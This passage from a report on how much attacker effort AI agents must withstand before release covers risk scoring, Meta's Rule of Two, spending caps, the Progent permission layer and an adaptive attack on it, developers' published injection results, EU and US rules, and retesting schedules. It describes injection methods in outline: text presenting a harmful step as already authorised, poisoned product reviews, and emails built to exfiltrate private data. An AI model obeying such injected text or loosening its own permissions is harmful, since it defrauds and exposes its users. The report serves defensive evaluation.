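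*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, links each of an agent's capabilities to particular risks and controls. These capabilities include searching the internet, making transactions, running code and managing files. The deploying organisation rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and must address those that reach its thresholds for both.

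Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two invented agents. A research assistant with three capabilities has 38 possible risks, of which 10 reach the thresholds. An agent that builds web apps has seven capabilities and 48 possible risks, of which 25 do. Part of the difference arises because the organisation with the app builder is more cautious and sets a lower threshold for likelihood.

The effect of permissions is clearer in the scores for individual risks. For the app builder, deleting database files scores 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* scores the same risk 1 for both for a fact-checking agent, because that agent can only read. But injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood for the fact checker, since a hijacked one could spread false information widely. The break-even rule would probably set a low requirement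 for this agent, because misleading it may earn an attacker little. GovTech's ratings are closer to the method that starts from harm.

A tester can't work out from a likelihood of 5 how strong an attacker to use. An organisation could make the scale more useful by defining each level in attacker-days. A 5 could mean, for example, that a working attack takes less than one attacker-day to find.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses three properties instead of scores: the agent processes untrusted content, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate with the outside. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect prompt injections. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

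An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and sends replies has all three. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or have the user approve messages to new recipients. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the web and then get access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally.

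Meta's rule doesn't need estimates of n, q or v because it assumes that an injection will succeed and limits the consequences. But it can't distinguish degrees of risk. The invented shopping and coding agents each have all three properties and would need the same supervision, although one should withstand about twelve times as much attacker effort as the other. A shopping agent with a $5 spending limit would also be treated the same as one with a $5,000 limit. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover lesser consequences such as misinformation in an agent's answers, so a hijacked summariser could misinform its users and still satisfy the rule.

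### Lowering the requirement

Suppose tests of the shopping agent suggest that a working attack costs about $50,000 to find, roughly a tenth of the required $499,000. Making the model ten times as hard to hijack may be impossible before the release date. The developer can instead reduce what a hijacked agent can do by enough to lower the requirement to $50,000.

| Change to the shopping agent | New input | Required effort |
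|---|---|---|
| None | | $499,000 |
| Cap what a hijacker can spend at $50 per user | v = $50 | $49,000 |
| Ask users to approve payments; they reject half of the fraudulent ones | q = 0.5% | $249,000 |
| Ask users to approve payments; they reject 95% of the fraudulent ones | q = 0.05% | $24,000 |
| Combine the $50 cap with 95% rejection | v = $50, q = 0.05% | $1,500 |
| Remove payments, leaving $5 of data per user | v = $5 | $4,000 |

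The cap brings the requirement just within what the agent can withstand. It has to apply to the total over a day or a month, because a hijacker can get around a limit on each payment by making more payments. A cap also helps a developer who doesn't know v, because it limits the direct theft. Releasing the agent to a limited number of users similarly limits n.

If users reject 95% of fraudulent payments, approval lowers the requirement more than the cap does, but if they reject only 50%, the requirement is still five times too high. Meta warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and frequent requests probably make this worse. A developer could measure the rejection rate by including simulated fraudulent payments in a trial with real users. It makes sense to require approval only for acts that nobody can undo, such as sending money or publishing a message. GovTech Singapore's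 list of controls includes human validation of high-impact transactions, confirmation before an agent overwrites or deletes files, and a separate copy of the originals, which makes many deletions reversible.

The most direct change for the coding agent is to remove its access to the secret. GovTech Singapore recommends that an agent making transactions log in through a separate service and never hold the credentials itself. Where an agent does need a key, the key can expire straight after use. If an expired key is worth $2,000 to a thief instead of $200,000, the required effort falls from $40,000 to $400. But a separate login service wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from requesting harmful actions through that service. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised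 to take there.

The company could also isolate untrusted content. One agent, with no access to the secret, would read bug reports from outsiders and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as the product version and an error number. A second agent, which can access the secret, would see those fields but not the original reports. This keeps most injected instructions away from the second agent, but it also removes details that might have helped that agent fix the bug.

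All these changes make the agent less useful. For some customers, a shopping agent that can't pay may not be worth having. The changes also work only if a hijacked model can't undo them. An injection can override an instruction in the system prompt to spend no more than $50, so the limit has to be in software that the model doesn't control.

### Progent and an adaptive test of it

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces permissions in this way. It sits between an agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule can allow a tool only with certain settings. For example, it can let the agent send chat messages only to the user's own account. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

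In Progent, an AI model writes the permission rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker could exploit this because the model reads the same hostile text as the agent. Progent passes each proposed change to a solver, a conventional program that checks logical statements. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while those that add any need approval, either from a person or from a fixed setting that accepts or denies all such requests. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 6% of the changes added permissions, so a person would not have been asked for approval very often.

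In Shi and colleagues' tests on that benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when set to accept every added permission. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each addition, no attack succeeded. But these attacks came from a fixed suite, and most of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also looked strong until attackers adapted to them.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent against an attack tailored to it. The injected text presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, so that the model writing the rules would add permission for it. The researchers used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. They ran eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo categories against all the injection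 goals, and repeated the experiment three times.

| Category | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging (Slack) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, which on average did worse than the standard one, perhaps because the gentler wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, since the small model ignored those injections even without a defence. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded about twice as often as the standard one. That increase of 1.8 percentage points is larger than the run-to-run standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3 points), though Narisetty and colleagues dismiss it as too small to matter.

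Under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls with Progent. The small model's poor rules may explain much of the lost performance, because Shi and colleagues saw little loss when they used GPT-4o to write the rules.

This is modest evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues tried one handwritten template on one weak model, and didn't run a search program that revises the text after each failure. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same approach, but they acknowledge these limits and call the result preliminary. If a permission layer cut the success rate of attacks on the shopping agent sixfold, as Progent did here, the required effort would fall from $499,000 to about $82,000, which is still more than the $50,000 the agent can withstand.

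The model that writes the rules remains a weak point. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the model to relax the restrictions. The solver would detect the added permission, but this helps only if whoever reviews it rejects it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve the wrong request. They also note that Progent doesn't yet work for agents that click on a screen, and that it can't stop an injection that only changes what the agent tells the user.

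An attacker may not need the agent to have any new permissions. If a user asks for running shoes under $100, the rules have to let the agent buy them, and an injected product review could steer it to a fraudulent shop that sells them. Every tool call would be within the rules. Narisetty and colleagues didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions, but they plan to study them next. Until someone tests them, a developer should assume that such attacks can succeed and set the spending cap at an amount users could afford to lose.

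## Release rules in use and how long a result stays valid

A requirement for how much attacker effort an agent must withstand affects a release only if a bad test result can stop that release. This requires a pass mark that somebody commits to before the test, such as "We won't release this agent if attackers break more than 4 of 40 scenarios." Developers publish many measurements of injection resistance, such as "Attackers broke 4 of 40 scenarios," but pass marks are hard to find.

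### What developers commit to

Anthropic publishes the most detailed results, based on 200 automated attempts per scenario in coding and computer use and ten tries with red-teamers' attacks in browsing. But neither its July system card for Claude Opus 5 nor its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an injection success rate that would have held back the model's release. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on sale even though the stronger coding attacker had broken 36 of 40 scenarios with probes on. That decision may have been reasonable, since Anthropic considers this attacker far better placed than a real one, but outsiders can't tell what result would have changed it.

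For some other risks, Anthropic does set thresholds in advance. Its compliance framework has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of an influence campaign. The second requires, among other things, that it run such a campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Unlike a pass mark for injection, these thresholds concern a model's capabilities rather than its resistance to attack. They also leave room for judgement. A version of the September model with reduced harmlessness training scored in the range for the second tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the model had reached the top of the test's scale and the targets were simulated people.

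Anthropic's treatment of jailbreaks comes closer to setting a required level of effort. It rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. The last two criteria resemble the smartcard score for repeating an attack. In one jailbreak test described in the September card, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get past the model's safeguards against hacking. The injection results include neither a severity scale nor working hours, although Anthropic checked by hand that the successful browsing attacks were all in low-severity scenarios.

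Developers also don't always finish every test before releasing a model. Earlier system cards, such as Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5, covered a live bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model in July.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated test of an email agent. The agent receives an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned private information, such as a passport number, and then has to summarise an email that the attacker wrote. An attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address. The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, so the same email has to work across many different conversations.

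Three programs write the emails. The first uses a model to propose texts and revise them according to a score for how likely each is to succeed. The second starts with a plain request and adds random characters, keeping those that raise the score. The third uses only the agent's written replies, which is closer to the information an outsider would have. Google uses the results to track improvements and strengthen its models, but its description gives no query limit or success rate that would block a release.

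OpenAI's GPT-Red is the strongest attacker that any developer has described. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A company that holds this view can't require an agent to withstand every possible attack before release.

Meta's Rule of Two is the closest of these to a release rule, because it determines before any test which combinations of permissions need supervision. It assumes that an injection will succeed, so it doesn't specify an attacker or a level of effort. The Frontier Model Forum's joint brief doesn't set a level either. It notes that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks and adversarial testing methods, which makes it difficult to write a pass mark that several companies could share.

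### Launches that developers limited

Some developers have restricted a product because of prompt injection. Anthropic first released its Chrome extension in August 2025 as a research preview for 1,000 subscribers. In its tests at that point, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% succeeded with them. When Anthropic later launched a new version, it compared that version with the original set-up by testing both against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment.

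Under the break-even rule, a weak agent may be acceptable in a small preview but not afterwards. The developer should therefore decide beforehand what result would end the preview. Otherwise, they are likely to end it in response to demand for the product.

OpenAI took a different approach in February 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people at high risk of attack. It restricts the tools that an attacker could use to send data out through prompt injection. ChatGPT remains available without the setting, and users who turn it on lose some functions.

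### A pass mark applied to published results

A pass mark has to specify the attacker and the configuration as well as how many scenarios the attacker may break. Suppose Anthropic had promised to release Opus 5 only if an attacker with 200 attempts broke at most 4 of the 40 coding scenarios with probes on. The model would have passed in July, when the attacker broke 4. It would have failed in September, when the older attacker broke 11, in a test that counted answers from the fallback model for the first time, and the stronger attacker broke all 40.

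It also has to allow for chance. If the 40 scenarios are a random sample of those the agent will face, 4 broken scenarios are consistent with a true share of broken scenarios from about 3% to 24%. To show with 95% confidence that the true share is below 10%, a developer would have to require zero breaks in the 40, since even one would leave an upper limit of 11%.

An average over different kinds of harm can mislead as well. CAISI's test with an average success rate of 57% covered five attacks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script was among the more successful attacks and among the most dangerous, because it can enable many others. A developer could meet a pass mark set for the average by preventing harmless emails while the script attack still worked. Separate pass marks for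 each type of harm would prevent this.

### What official rules require

Official rules mostly ask for "appropriate" security and leave the level to the developer.

| Rule | Attacker | Effort the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Unauthorised third parties | None stated; measures must suit the circumstances and risks |
| prEN 18282, draft EU standard | None named in its summary | None stated in its summary |
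| EU Cyber Resilience Act | None named | None stated; "appropriate" security based on the risks |
| EUCC, "substantial" | Limited skills and resources | AVA_VAN.1 or 2 |
| EUCC, "high" | Significant skills and resources | AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | None named | None stated; each organisation sets its own risk tolerance |
| CAISI's work on agent hijacking | Red-teamers who adapt to the target | None stated |

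Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so it usually wouldn't cover an ordinary email assistant. It requires these systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. That description fits indirect injection, although the article doesn't name it among the attacks it lists, which include poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

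The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the supporting standards were late. The new dates would be 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 at the latest for the products. Developers need to check which date now applies to their kind of system. The draft standard prEN 18282 could eventually set the missing level of attacker effort that a system must withstand.

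The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, which would include an agent that users install as a desktop program. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning those an adversary could use effectively in practice. A manufacturer that knows of an injection text with a 1% success rate must decide whether that counts as exploitable, and the answer could reasonably differ between an agent that reads one company's invoices and one that reads the open web. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability.

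EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, is the only rule in the table that connects a type of attacker to a measurable effort, through the AVA_VAN levels. The scheme is voluntary unless another law requires it, and evaluators would still have to adapt the scoring to agents.

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its risk management framework calls for organisations to assess security but doesn't prescribe how much risk they may accept. A 2025 NIST taxonomy classifies attackers on AI by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, and includes indirect injection, but sets no level for any of them. CAISI, which is part of NIST, recommends adaptive attacks and repeated attempts wherever an attacker could make them, but doesn't recommend a number.

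That could change soon. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six US companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The announcement leaves open whether those standards will cover prompt injection. If they only require a company to have a testing process, an auditor could confirm that the company followed it without judging whether the tests were hard enough.

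### Why results expire

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, 60 days later. Showing that a 10-day attack has at most a 5% chance of success takes 584 person-days of testing without a successful attack. Fourteen full-time testers would have needed about 60 days to complete that testing.

A new model is the most obvious change that can affect a product's resistance to attack, but adding a fallback model or changing a default setting can affect it too. Gray Swan mislabelled its July runs because Anthropic's newest models had begun to use extended reasoning unless the caller switched it off. Such a change can affect a company that builds on someone else's model even if the company's own code stays the same.

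Tools can change in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent may inherit security weaknesses from its tools without its developer knowing. Memory can also change how an agent behaves, but more slowly. An agent that stores a false statement in March may still act on it in June, and a test that starts every run with an empty memory would miss this.

Attackers improve even if the agent stays the same. CAISI's red-teamers developed their attacks on simulated office tasks, and the attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments. One team's work can therefore undermine results for deployments it has never seen. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment without any safeguards failed in February 2026. In July, attackers broke 38 of 40 scenarios in a coding test of the later Opus 4.8 with reasoning turned off.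 The two results don't show how much of the difference came from the model, the attacker or the scenarios, but nobody should have relied on the February result to judge the later model.

### A benchmark that stopped discriminating

A test can also stop being informative. Anthropic reported results on the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark until mid-2026, then retired it because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The scores no longer helped much to distinguish one Claude model from the next or to compare Claude with other companies' models.

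Suppose a benchmark has 100 independent attacks, and each succeeds 0.1% of the time against one agent and 1% of the time against another. The first agent has a 90% chance of a perfect score and the second has a 37% chance. Both will get perfect scores about a third of the time, even though attacks succeed ten times as often against the second. A developer that set a pass mark on such a benchmark would keep passing while learning less from each release.

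Anthropic replaced ART with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. The new benchmark has more varied and realistic scenarios, includes agents that operate a computer through its screen, and distinguishes models better when attackers get few attempts. Two months later, after Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark, Anthropic stopped reporting results for some older models that had been targets in recent competitions. Competitors had tailored attacks to those models, so the models looked weaker than ones that had not been targeted.

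Scores on a new test can't be compared with scores on the test it replaces. Running both tests on the same models for one release solves most of this problem. Anthropic did this with the two versions of its coding attacker, so readers can see that the improved attacker caused most of the jump to 40 broken scenarios, rather than a change in Opus 5.

### How certification deals with age

Certification bodies have long had to decide when a result is no longer valid. An EUCC certificate lasts at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. It covers one version of a product, and if the manufacturer changes that version, the certification body decides whether the change is minor or needs a new evaluation. The scheme also provides for reassessing a product that hasn't changed, since new attacks may have made it less secure. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act treat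 a substantial modification as a reason to assess a product again.

Five years would be far too long for an agent whose model lasts two months, but separating the two kinds of review is useful. An agent that has changed needs to be tested with new attacks, but rescoring the old ones may be enough if it hasn't changed. In the earlier purchasing example, the expert's attack scored 21 points. If a free program later lets a proficient attacker carry it out within a week using standard equipment, its score drops to 11, and the agent's rating falls without another test. Smartcard evaluators do something similar when they stop giving credit for inventing a technique after a set date. To rescore attacks this way, a developer has to record the time, skill, knowledge and equipment that each successful one took.

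### When to test again

A fixed expiry date is a useful backstop, but most of the events that make a result out of date don't follow a calendar.

| Event | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| A new main model, fallback model or safety classifier | Repeat the full test, including adaptive attacks |
| A changed default, system prompt or approval rule | Rerun the fixed suite; repeat the adaptive test if results get worse |
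| A new tool, data source or form of memory | Attack the new route and recalculate the required effort |
| Higher spending limits or many more users | Recalculate the required effort and compare it with the last result |
| A published attack or a successful bounty claim | Try it at once, then try variations |
| A leaked system prompt or design document | Test again with attackers who have it |
| A much better or cheaper attack program | Repeat the automated test with the same budget in dollars |
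| Near-perfect scores for several releases | Replace the benchmark, running old and new together once |

A shopping agent that passed in a preview with 1,000 users can fail as soon as its developer opens it to everyone, because the attacker effort it must withstand can rise even if the agent is no easier to hijack. Recalculating the required effort takes minutes and needs no testers, so developers have little reason to skip it.

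Small changes are harder to deal with. A team that edits its system prompt twenty times a week can't bring in experts each time. It could instead run a fixed suite of 40 scenarios with ten attempts at each, which would cost $720 per change at the earlier illustrative price of $1.80 per attempt, or $14,400 a week. A suite of that size would catch a serious loss of resistance but not a new weakness that only an adaptive attacker would find, so the team should also run a full test once enough small changes have accumulated.

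### Continuous testing and its cost

A developer can also run an automated attacker continuously. The main benefit is that the developer may find a working attack soon after it becomes possible, before criminals have used it many times. The Frontier Model Forum expects safeguards to need continuous reassessment as agents change.

Suppose a developer tests every M weeks, and each test has a chance d of finding an attack that criminals have begun to use. If the attack can appear at any time between tests, the average delay before the developer finds it is

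M × (1 ÷ d − 1 ÷ 2) weeks

On the invented shopping agent, each exposure earns a thief $4.99 on average. If the thief can reach 10,000 copies a week and the developer fixes the weakness as soon as it finds the attack, the thief's average income before the fix is as follows.

| Tests | Chance that a test finds the attack | Average delay | Thief's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 13 weeks | 100% | 6.5 weeks | $324,000 |
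| Every week | 100% | 0.5 weeks | $25,000 |
| Every week | 50% | 1.5 weeks | $75,000 |
| Every week | 10% | 9.5 weeks | $474,000 |

Perfect weekly tests reduce the required effort to below the $50,000 that this agent was assumed to withstand, with no change to the model or its permissions. But a weekly test that finds only one attack in ten does worse than a thorough test every quarter. The formula also assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding an attack, whereas an automated attacker that repeats the same few tricks could miss the same attack every week for a year.

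At the earlier prices, 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios cost $15,040 a run, including the attacking model. Weekly runs would cost about $782,000 a year, and quarterly runs about $60,000. If the attacker starts each attempt when the model reads the hostile text, weekly runs cost about $108,000 a year. A company with millions of users can afford any of these. A small firm that builds an agent on someone else's model may not be able to, and would do better to run a smaller suite each week, buy a full test for major changes, and keep the agent's permissions narrow.

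The larger expense is probably staff. Somebody has to check whether each reported attack really succeeded, fix the weakness, and check that the agent can still do legitimate work. Continuous testing also makes its scenarios less informative, because a developer who repairs the agent after every failure gradually fits it to the test. Anthropic keeps its browsing scenarios out of training for this reason. A developer who tests every week needs a second set of scenarios that the people making the fixes never see, and has to replace part of it regularly.
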